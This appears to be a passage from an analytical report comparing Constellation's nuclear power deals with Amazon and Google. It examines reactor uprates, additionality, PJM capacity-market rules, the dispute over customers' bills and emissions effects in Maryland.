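Amazon's new output depends on two reactors and Google's on 11, so a single failure would hurt Amazon more. If one Calvert Cliffs uprate failed, Amazon would lose half its new output. A failure at one of Google's reactors would remove about 81 MW on average, or 9% of its new output.

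If each reactor had a 10% chance of a serious delay, independent of the others, the chance that at least one uprate ran late would be 19% for Amazon's two and 69% for Google's 11. The chance of delays to half or more of the new output would still be 19% for Amazon, but well under 1% for Google if its uprates were of equal size.

A delay in one project would make delays in others more likely. The two reactors at Calvert Cliffs are nearly identical, so a design problem in one would probably affect the other. Constellation also has to complete 13 uprates for Amazon and Google by the end of 2032, in many cases using the same specialist engineers and equipment makers. A late turbine supplier could delay several of Google's projects at once. Constellation has not said which customer's uprates would come first if parts or workers ran short.

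The existing output Amazon is buying also comes from one plant, while Google's 2,700 MW appears to come from a group of plants. A long shutdown of Calvert Cliffs would cut off Amazon's entire source, though Constellation might have to supply power from elsewhere if the contract is firm. Constellation could more easily cover the loss of one plant in Google's group.

Google shares some of Amazon's licensing risk. Salem's current licences expire in 2036 and 2040, so a 20-year purchase that began in the late 2020s or early 2030s would outlast both. But Salem is one of six plants in Google's deal, whereas all the power Amazon is buying comes from a plant that needs new licences.

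### Which company adds more supply

Google's deal would add more than four times as much new output as Amazon's, and some of it sooner. Corio says that Google has now "enabled" more than 1,500 MW of new nuclear capacity across the United States. That total includes Duane Arnold, which produced power until 2020, so it counts restored output as well as increases. Existing reactors can add only a limited amount of output, and Canary Media argues that the country also needs to restart closed reactors and build new ones.

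Constellation might have added some or all of the new output without either customer. Buyers of clean energy call the part that depends on them "additionality". Constellation was already considering as much as 1,000 MW of uprates in June 2025, and it proposed the 190 MW at Calvert Cliffs ten months before announcing the Amazon contract. The idea therefore did not come from the two contracts, but Constellation may not have gone ahead without a buyer.

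If Constellation had to repay the $4.3 billion cost of Google's uprates over 20 years at 8% interest, it would need about $438 million a year. At a 95% capacity factor, that is $59 for each new MWh. The output would earn almost exactly that in PJM's markets if energy averaged $45 per MWh and capacity stayed at its latest price, leaving nothing for fuel. A federal tax credit for 30% of the cost would reduce the required income to about $41 per MWh and leave a reasonable profit.

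Without a contract, the uprates could have made money if market prices held up for 20 years and the tax credit applied, but Constellation would have been taking a considerable risk. It would probably have gone ahead with the cheapest projects and postponed some of the others. Both buyers can fairly claim that they made new output more likely, but not that all of it depended on them.

Amazon's claim may be slightly stronger per megawatt, because the Calvert Cliffs work probably requires an expensive extended uprate, while some of Google's projects may be cheap measurement uprates that Constellation would have carried out anyway. But even if seven of Google's 11 reactors had measurement uprates, these would provide less than 170 MW of the 890 MW. The remaining 720 MW or so would be nearly four times Amazon's 190 MW.

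Constellation would probably have sought to renew Calvert Cliffs' licences without Amazon's commitment, though the commitment makes renewal a safer investment. At recent prices, PJM's reactors earn much more than they cost to run, and Constellation has renewed licences without this kind of support. The NRC approved another 20 years for Dresden in December 2025, about six months before Walmart and Constellation announced their agreement for power from that plant. In the unlikely case that Calvert Cliffs would otherwise have closed when its licences expired, Amazon could claim that its contract preserves 1,790 MW, twice the new output in Google's deal.

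Constellation makes a similar argument for Google's 2,700 MW agreement, saying the revenue will keep existing plants viable. It has not identified a plant that would close without Google's money, and high market prices weaken this claim as they do Amazon's.

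## What the contract does for the grid and other customers

The additionality of Amazon's purchase is the power that plants would not have produced without it. To measure it, we have to guess what would have happened without the contract. The answer differs for the 190 MW from the uprates, the 500 MW that Calvert Cliffs already produces, and anything the plant produces after its present licences end.

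### What would have happened without Amazon

The evidence is fairly good that the uprates would not happen without Amazon's contract. Constellation credited Amazon's commitment with "making the uprate possible", according to World Nuclear News. In November 2025, Constellation had listed the uprate among projects it could carry out "with customer support", so it was evidently looking for a buyer.

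Market prices alone might have been enough to justify the uprate, though. If it costs $570 million, Constellation would need about $37 per MWh to repay that over 20 years at 8% interest. That is well below the roughly $59 per MWh the new output would earn with energy at $45 per MWh and capacity at its latest price. If the uprate costs $920 million, about the same per megawatt as Google's, Constellation would need the federal tax credit for new clean generation to make a profit at those prices.

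Constellation could probably also have found another buyer, since Google signed for 890 MW of uprates six days later. If there was an even chance that the Calvert Cliffs uprate would have gone ahead without Amazon, the contract adds 95 MW on average rather than the full 190 MW. Amazon may only have brought the work forward. If it did so by three years, the extra output would be about 4.7 million MWh, or 4% of what Amazon is due to buy over 20 years.

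Amazon's purchase of 500 MW of existing output adds almost no generation before the plant's licences expire in 2034 and 2036, because Constellation would have kept the plant running without Amazon and sold the same power to someone else. American reactors cost roughly $30 per MWh to run, about half of what Calvert Cliffs could earn at recent prices, and a federal tax credit partly protects the plant from low prices through 2032.

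Output after the present licences end is the hardest part to judge. The reactors would have to close in 2034 and 2036 without an extension, as Constellation said in 2025, but it might extend the licences even without Amazon's contract. Suppose Constellation has to spend $2.1 billion to keep the existing 1,790 MW running for another 20 years. At 8% interest, that adds about $14 per MWh to the running cost, for a total of $44. The plant would still make money if it earned $59 per MWh. If energy prices fell to $35 per MWh and capacity prices returned to their 2024/25 level, it would earn only about $36 per MWh and lose money.

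The answer depends on power prices in the 2030s and 2040s, which nobody knows. Amazon's contract protects about a third of the plant's output against low prices, and Constellation would have to sell the rest at whatever price it could get.

Maryland might also have stepped in, as Illinois did for the Clinton plant. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, a state agency that represents residential customers, described a 2025 bill under which utility customers would back long-term purchases of nuclear power. The bill concerned new reactors, but a state that gets 40% of its generation from one old plant would have good reason to keep it open. If Maryland had stepped in, its electricity customers would have covered a cost that Amazon is now covering.

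The plant is so large that even a small effect on the renewal decision would matter. If, for illustration, the contract raised the chance of renewal from 90% to 95%, it would preserve about 90 MW on average, nearly half the 190 MW that the uprates add. Counting only the uprates could therefore understate what Amazon's money achieves.

### The balance of supply and demand

If Amazon uses the contract to supply 690 MW of new data centres, the uprates will add 190 MW and other power plants will have to cover the remaining 500 MW. Until the uprates arrive, those plants will have to cover all 690 MW.

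But some of the electricity may go to data centres and warehouses that Amazon already runs or would have built anyway. The calculation should include only demand that exists because of the contract.

| Share of the 690 MW that is extra demand | Extra demand (MW) | Needed from other plants before the uprates (MW) | Needed from other plants after the uprates (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 690 | 690 | 500 |
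| 50% | 345 | 345 | 155 |
| 27.5% | 190 | 190 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 190 MW surplus |

The contract leaves the grid better supplied only if it causes less than 190 MW of extra demand. This table attributes the uprates entirely to the contract. If Constellation would have built them anyway, the figures before and after the uprates would be the same.

The true share is probably well below 100%. Amazon does not need a nuclear contract to connect a data centre to the PJM grid, and it was expanding in Virginia and Ohio before this contract. But a predictable power price makes a new data centre less risky, and carbon-free electricity makes it easier to reconcile with Amazon's climate targets. The contract could therefore lead Amazon to build somewhat more in PJM than it otherwise would.

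An extra 500 MW is about 7% of the 6,831 MW by which PJM's latest capacity auction fell short. It is small compared with the growth PJM expects from all data centres. According to Power Magazine, a PJM filing in August 2026 showed peak demand rising by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for roughly 30,000 MW of that. Amazon's planned sites are probably in that forecast already, so adding 690 MW to it would count them twice.

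### Why the existing output stays on the grid

The reactors will keep sending the 500 MW of existing output into the PJM grid, so PJM can still call on the plant in an emergency and count its capacity when it plans for peak demand. If Amazon's electricity use does not change, other plants won't have to produce more when the contract begins.

A data centre behind a plant's meter has a different effect, which causes confusion. In a December report on co-location, the Maryland Public Service Commission (2024), which regulates the state's utilities, warned of "significant risks to reliability" from large new loads connected directly to existing plants, using Calvert Cliffs as an example. PJM had indicated that it would leave some of these loads out of parts of its planning, even though they would use capacity that other customers had been relying on.

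Other companies that want a long-term, fixed-price contract with Calvert Cliffs now have 500 MW less to bid for. They include the retail suppliers that serve households and like to fix their costs in advance. These companies can still buy from the market or from other plants, but they may have to pay a little more for the same certainty about price.

### The dispute over customers' bills

The critics' arguments about bills below concern data centres in general. World Nuclear News reports comments on this deal only from Constellation and Amazon, which both have an interest in it.

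PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half the cost of the last four capacity auctions to data centres. It wanted PJM to hold large new users in a queue until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. The monitor filed a complaint with FERC, the federal regulator, in November 2025, and FERC denied it, according to RTO Insider.

The monitor's argument would apply to any new data centres that Amazon supplies under the contract. How much they raised bills would depend on whether PJM's temporary ceiling on capacity prices was still in place. When an auction reaches the ceiling, extra demand cannot push the price higher, so existing customers avoid a bigger capacity bill. Amazon's sites would also take on a small share of the capacity costs that others now pay. But supply would be less reliable, because PJM would be further short of the capacity it needs.

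Without the ceiling, the extra demand could raise the price for everyone. An increase of $1 per MW-day on the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July would cost about $50 million a year. In January, PJM (2026) asked for views on keeping a ceiling for the auctions covering 2028/29 and 2029/30. Amazon's deliveries may start after those years and will continue for 20 years.

Constellation responded to the complaint about bills in November 2025, saying that its investments come at no cost to Maryland's families and businesses and that it bears "100% of the risks" of overruns and delays. In 2026 testimony to Maryland's legislature, it added that it had invested more than $1 billion in the state with no guarantee of recovering the money from captive customers. This is a good answer to the concern that households will pay for the uprate directly, but it does not address the monitor's point that new demand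 raises the market price of power from every plant.

Constellation also argued that the cost of generation in PJM had stayed flat for more than 15 years and that utilities' spending on poles and wires was the main cause of higher bills. That was already hard to defend in November 2025, after the capacity price had risen ninefold in a year, and PJM's wholesale costs have since risen sharply again. The company agrees with the critics that PJM should forecast demand more accurately.

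Maryland's People's Counsel has concentrated on costs that reach the state's households:

- **Overall cost.** The office estimated in 2025 that forecast demand from data centres could cost Maryland customers $800 million, according to The Banner.
- **Transmission.** It complained to FERC that PJM makes customers pay for lines that data centres need and that do not benefit them. Maryland lawmakers backed the complaint, as Howland (2026) reported in *Maryland lawmakers back data center transmission cost complaint at FERC*.
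- **Emergency supplies.** It put the possible cost to customers of PJM's special purchase of extra capacity at up to $562 million, according to Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*.
- **Old power plants.** PJM pays some plants to stay open past their planned closing dates until new transmission lines can replace them. David Lapp, the People's Counsel, blamed forecast data centre growth for an extension of these payments, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel, and said PJM should reconsider who covers them.

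Amazon's offer to pay for line upgrades at its planned campus beside the plant partly addressed concerns about transmission. Mike Fradette, an energy specialist at Amazon Web Services, said the upgrades could also help with grid capacity. The local electric cooperative said any data centre in its area must pay the full cost of the equipment needed to connect and serve it.

Those promises were about a project Amazon has since abandoned, and they dealt mainly with the local connection. The People's Counsel is also worried about large regional lines, whose costs PJM spreads across many utilities. A data centre can pay for its own substation and still add to the need for a regional line that customers in another state help fund.

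FERC has shared some of the concern about the special purchase. It approved only part of PJM's plan and questioned how PJM would divide the costs. PJM then postponed the auction, which it had planned to open for offers on 30 September 2026, the day Constellation announced the Amazon contract. The commission's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

The Amazon contract may spare other customers the cost of replacing Calvert Cliffs by making the renewal of the plant's licences more likely. If the plant closed in the 2030s, PJM could need new transmission lines to replace it and might have to pay for other plants to stay open while utilities built the lines. Exelon, BGE's owner, doubled its cost estimate for that kind of transmission work near Baltimore to more than $1.5 billion in about 18 months.

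If new demand is the same with or without the contract, other customers are probably slightly better off with it, because Amazon pays to support new output. They are worse off if the contract leads Amazon to add much more demand than the plant adds supply. Most of the critics' arguments are against the growth of data centres, which would continue if Amazon cancelled the contract.

### PJM's plan for large users to bring their own power

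PJM has tried to deal with the shortage by encouraging large new users to bring their own power. Its January 2026 version of this approach, "Bring Your Own New Generation", was voluntary. Users that brought new plants would be connected to the grid faster, and those that did not would have their power cut earlier in a shortage.

By July the name had become "Bring Your Own New Capacity". PJM's board held that new users without enough supply should not make service less reliable for existing customers (PJM, 2026). PJM's members had preferred a voluntary registry of large users, but the board thought this would not do enough to cover the shortfall, according to E&E News' *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*.

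PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) sets out how the July plan would have worked. The plan applied only to demand that began after 1 June 2027 at sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. These sites could connect without new capacity, but in a shortage utilities would have to reduce the sites' use within ten minutes, before PJM called on its usual emergency programmes. The sites could switch to backup generators instead, and they would be paid for the reduction with money from other customers who benefited.

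The Amazon contract would have met only part of this standard:

| PJM's July 2026 condition | How the contract compares |
|---|---|
| Uprates count, but only the added output | The 190 MW would qualify |
| Capacity that had already cleared earlier auctions does not count | The 500 MW would not qualify |
| Delayed retirements do not count | Renewing the licences would not turn the existing output into new capacity |
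| The new capacity can be anywhere in PJM | Calvert Cliffs could cover a data centre in Ohio or Virginia |
| Users remain subject to cuts until the capacity is running | Protection would begin in stages between 2030 and 2032 |

The lack of a location rule matters because Amazon no longer plans to build beside the plant. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* explains that a data centre's electricity supplier could cite a contract for new capacity elsewhere on the grid. Constellation could have been that supplier for any sites covered by its retail agreement with Amazon. States and local utilities could still have added location rules.

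PJM would have compared the uprates' accredited capacity with the data centres' peak demand. In recent auctions it has credited reactors with about 95% of their output and required around 92 to 94 MW of accredited capacity for every 100 MW of peak demand. On those figures, the uprates would cover about 195 MW of demand. If Amazon built 690 MW of data centres, nearly 500 MW would remain exposed to cuts.

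That exposure would be limited because PJM would assign cuts only up to the size of its capacity shortfall. If new users without their own capacity totalled 10,000 MW and the shortfall was 6,831 MW, as in the latest auction, about 68% of their demand would be subject to cuts. Amazon's share would be around 340 MW if utilities divided the cuts evenly, and PJM would use them only in an actual shortage. The cuts would not affect Amazon's existing data centres.

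Two other parts of the plan could have lowered customers' bills. For ten years, the owner of the new capacity would have had to offer it in PJM's auctions and accept any price, which tends to lower the price. PJM would also have left additional large users out of its forecasts for auctions from 2029/30 onward until there was enough new supply to serve them. This would have reduced the effect of Amazon's uncovered demand on what other customers paid for capacity.

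In October 2026, however, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that PJM's method for cutting off large users intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Only two small pieces survived, according to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026). Amazon therefore does not have to meet the July standard, though state regulators could adopt a similar one for data centres.

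PJM returned to FERC in November with a different proposal, which would study requests from large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association thinks this would slow both down, and he called the result a "mega queue" in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026). If Constellation still needs permission to send the extra 190 MW into the grid, its request could end up in that review.

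### The 270 MW contract

Constellation adds capacity in other ways under a later 270 MW contract, which it disclosed in November 2026. That contract uses the hybrid product that Martucci described, which adds batteries, other generation and demand response to existing reactors.

Such a contract can help at peak times without adding much energy. A new 270 MW data centre would need about 250 MW of accredited capacity under PJM's July rules. PJM has recently credited four-hour batteries with a little over half their output, so meeting that requirement with batteries alone would take roughly 430 to 500 MW of them. The batteries could supply power during a few hours of shortage, but they would first have to charge from the grid and would lose some energy doing so.

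The data centre would use nearly 2.4 million MWh a year if it ran constantly at 270 MW. If the reactors produced no more than before, other plants on the grid would have to supply that energy. The Calvert Cliffs uprates add less capacity than the 270 MW contract covers, but they produce about 1.6 million MWh of new electricity a year. Amazon's contract is therefore likely to do more than batteries or demand response for the year-round supply of clean power, although those could help with peak shortages several years sooner.

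### Jobs, taxes and emissions in Maryland

Amazon has not said how many of the "hundreds of jobs" it credits to the contract would be new. Calvert Cliffs will need few permanent staff beyond its present 800 or so to produce 10% more power. The uprate should bring temporary work for engineers and construction crews, much of it during refuelling shutdowns. The contract would have a larger effect on employment if it made the plant more likely to stay open after 2036.

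The plant pays $23 million a year in property taxes, or about $250 for each of Calvert County's roughly 93,000 residents. New equipment could raise the plant's taxable value, but neither company has published an estimate. The contract does not replace the tax revenue the county might have received from Amazon's abandoned campus.

Constellation said in November 2025 that the uprate would provide more electricity than all of Maryland's existing wind and solar generation. The claim can only be true of annual output, because the maximum output of the state's solar panels alone is much higher than the uprate's 190 MW. Even then, it probably leaves out rooftop panels. Judging by the plant's present share of the state's generation, the uprate would raise the clean share of that generation from about 50% to 52%. Closing the plant without replacing it would cut the clean share to about 17%.

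The contract's effect on carbon dioxide emissions depends on how much new electricity demand it creates. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per MWh. If Amazon would have used the same electricity anyway, and the added output from the uprates replaces gas, emissions would fall by about 0.6 million tonnes a year. If all 690 MW is extra demand, and gas plants supply the 500 MW that the uprates don't cover, emissions would rise by about 1.7 million tonnes a year. Many of those gas plants would be in other states, so Maryland's own emissions might change much less.

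Keeping the existing reactors open would avoid far more emissions than the uprates could. If gas replaced all 1,790 MW, emissions across the grid would rise by about 6 million tonnes a year, nearly ten times what the uprates could avoid.
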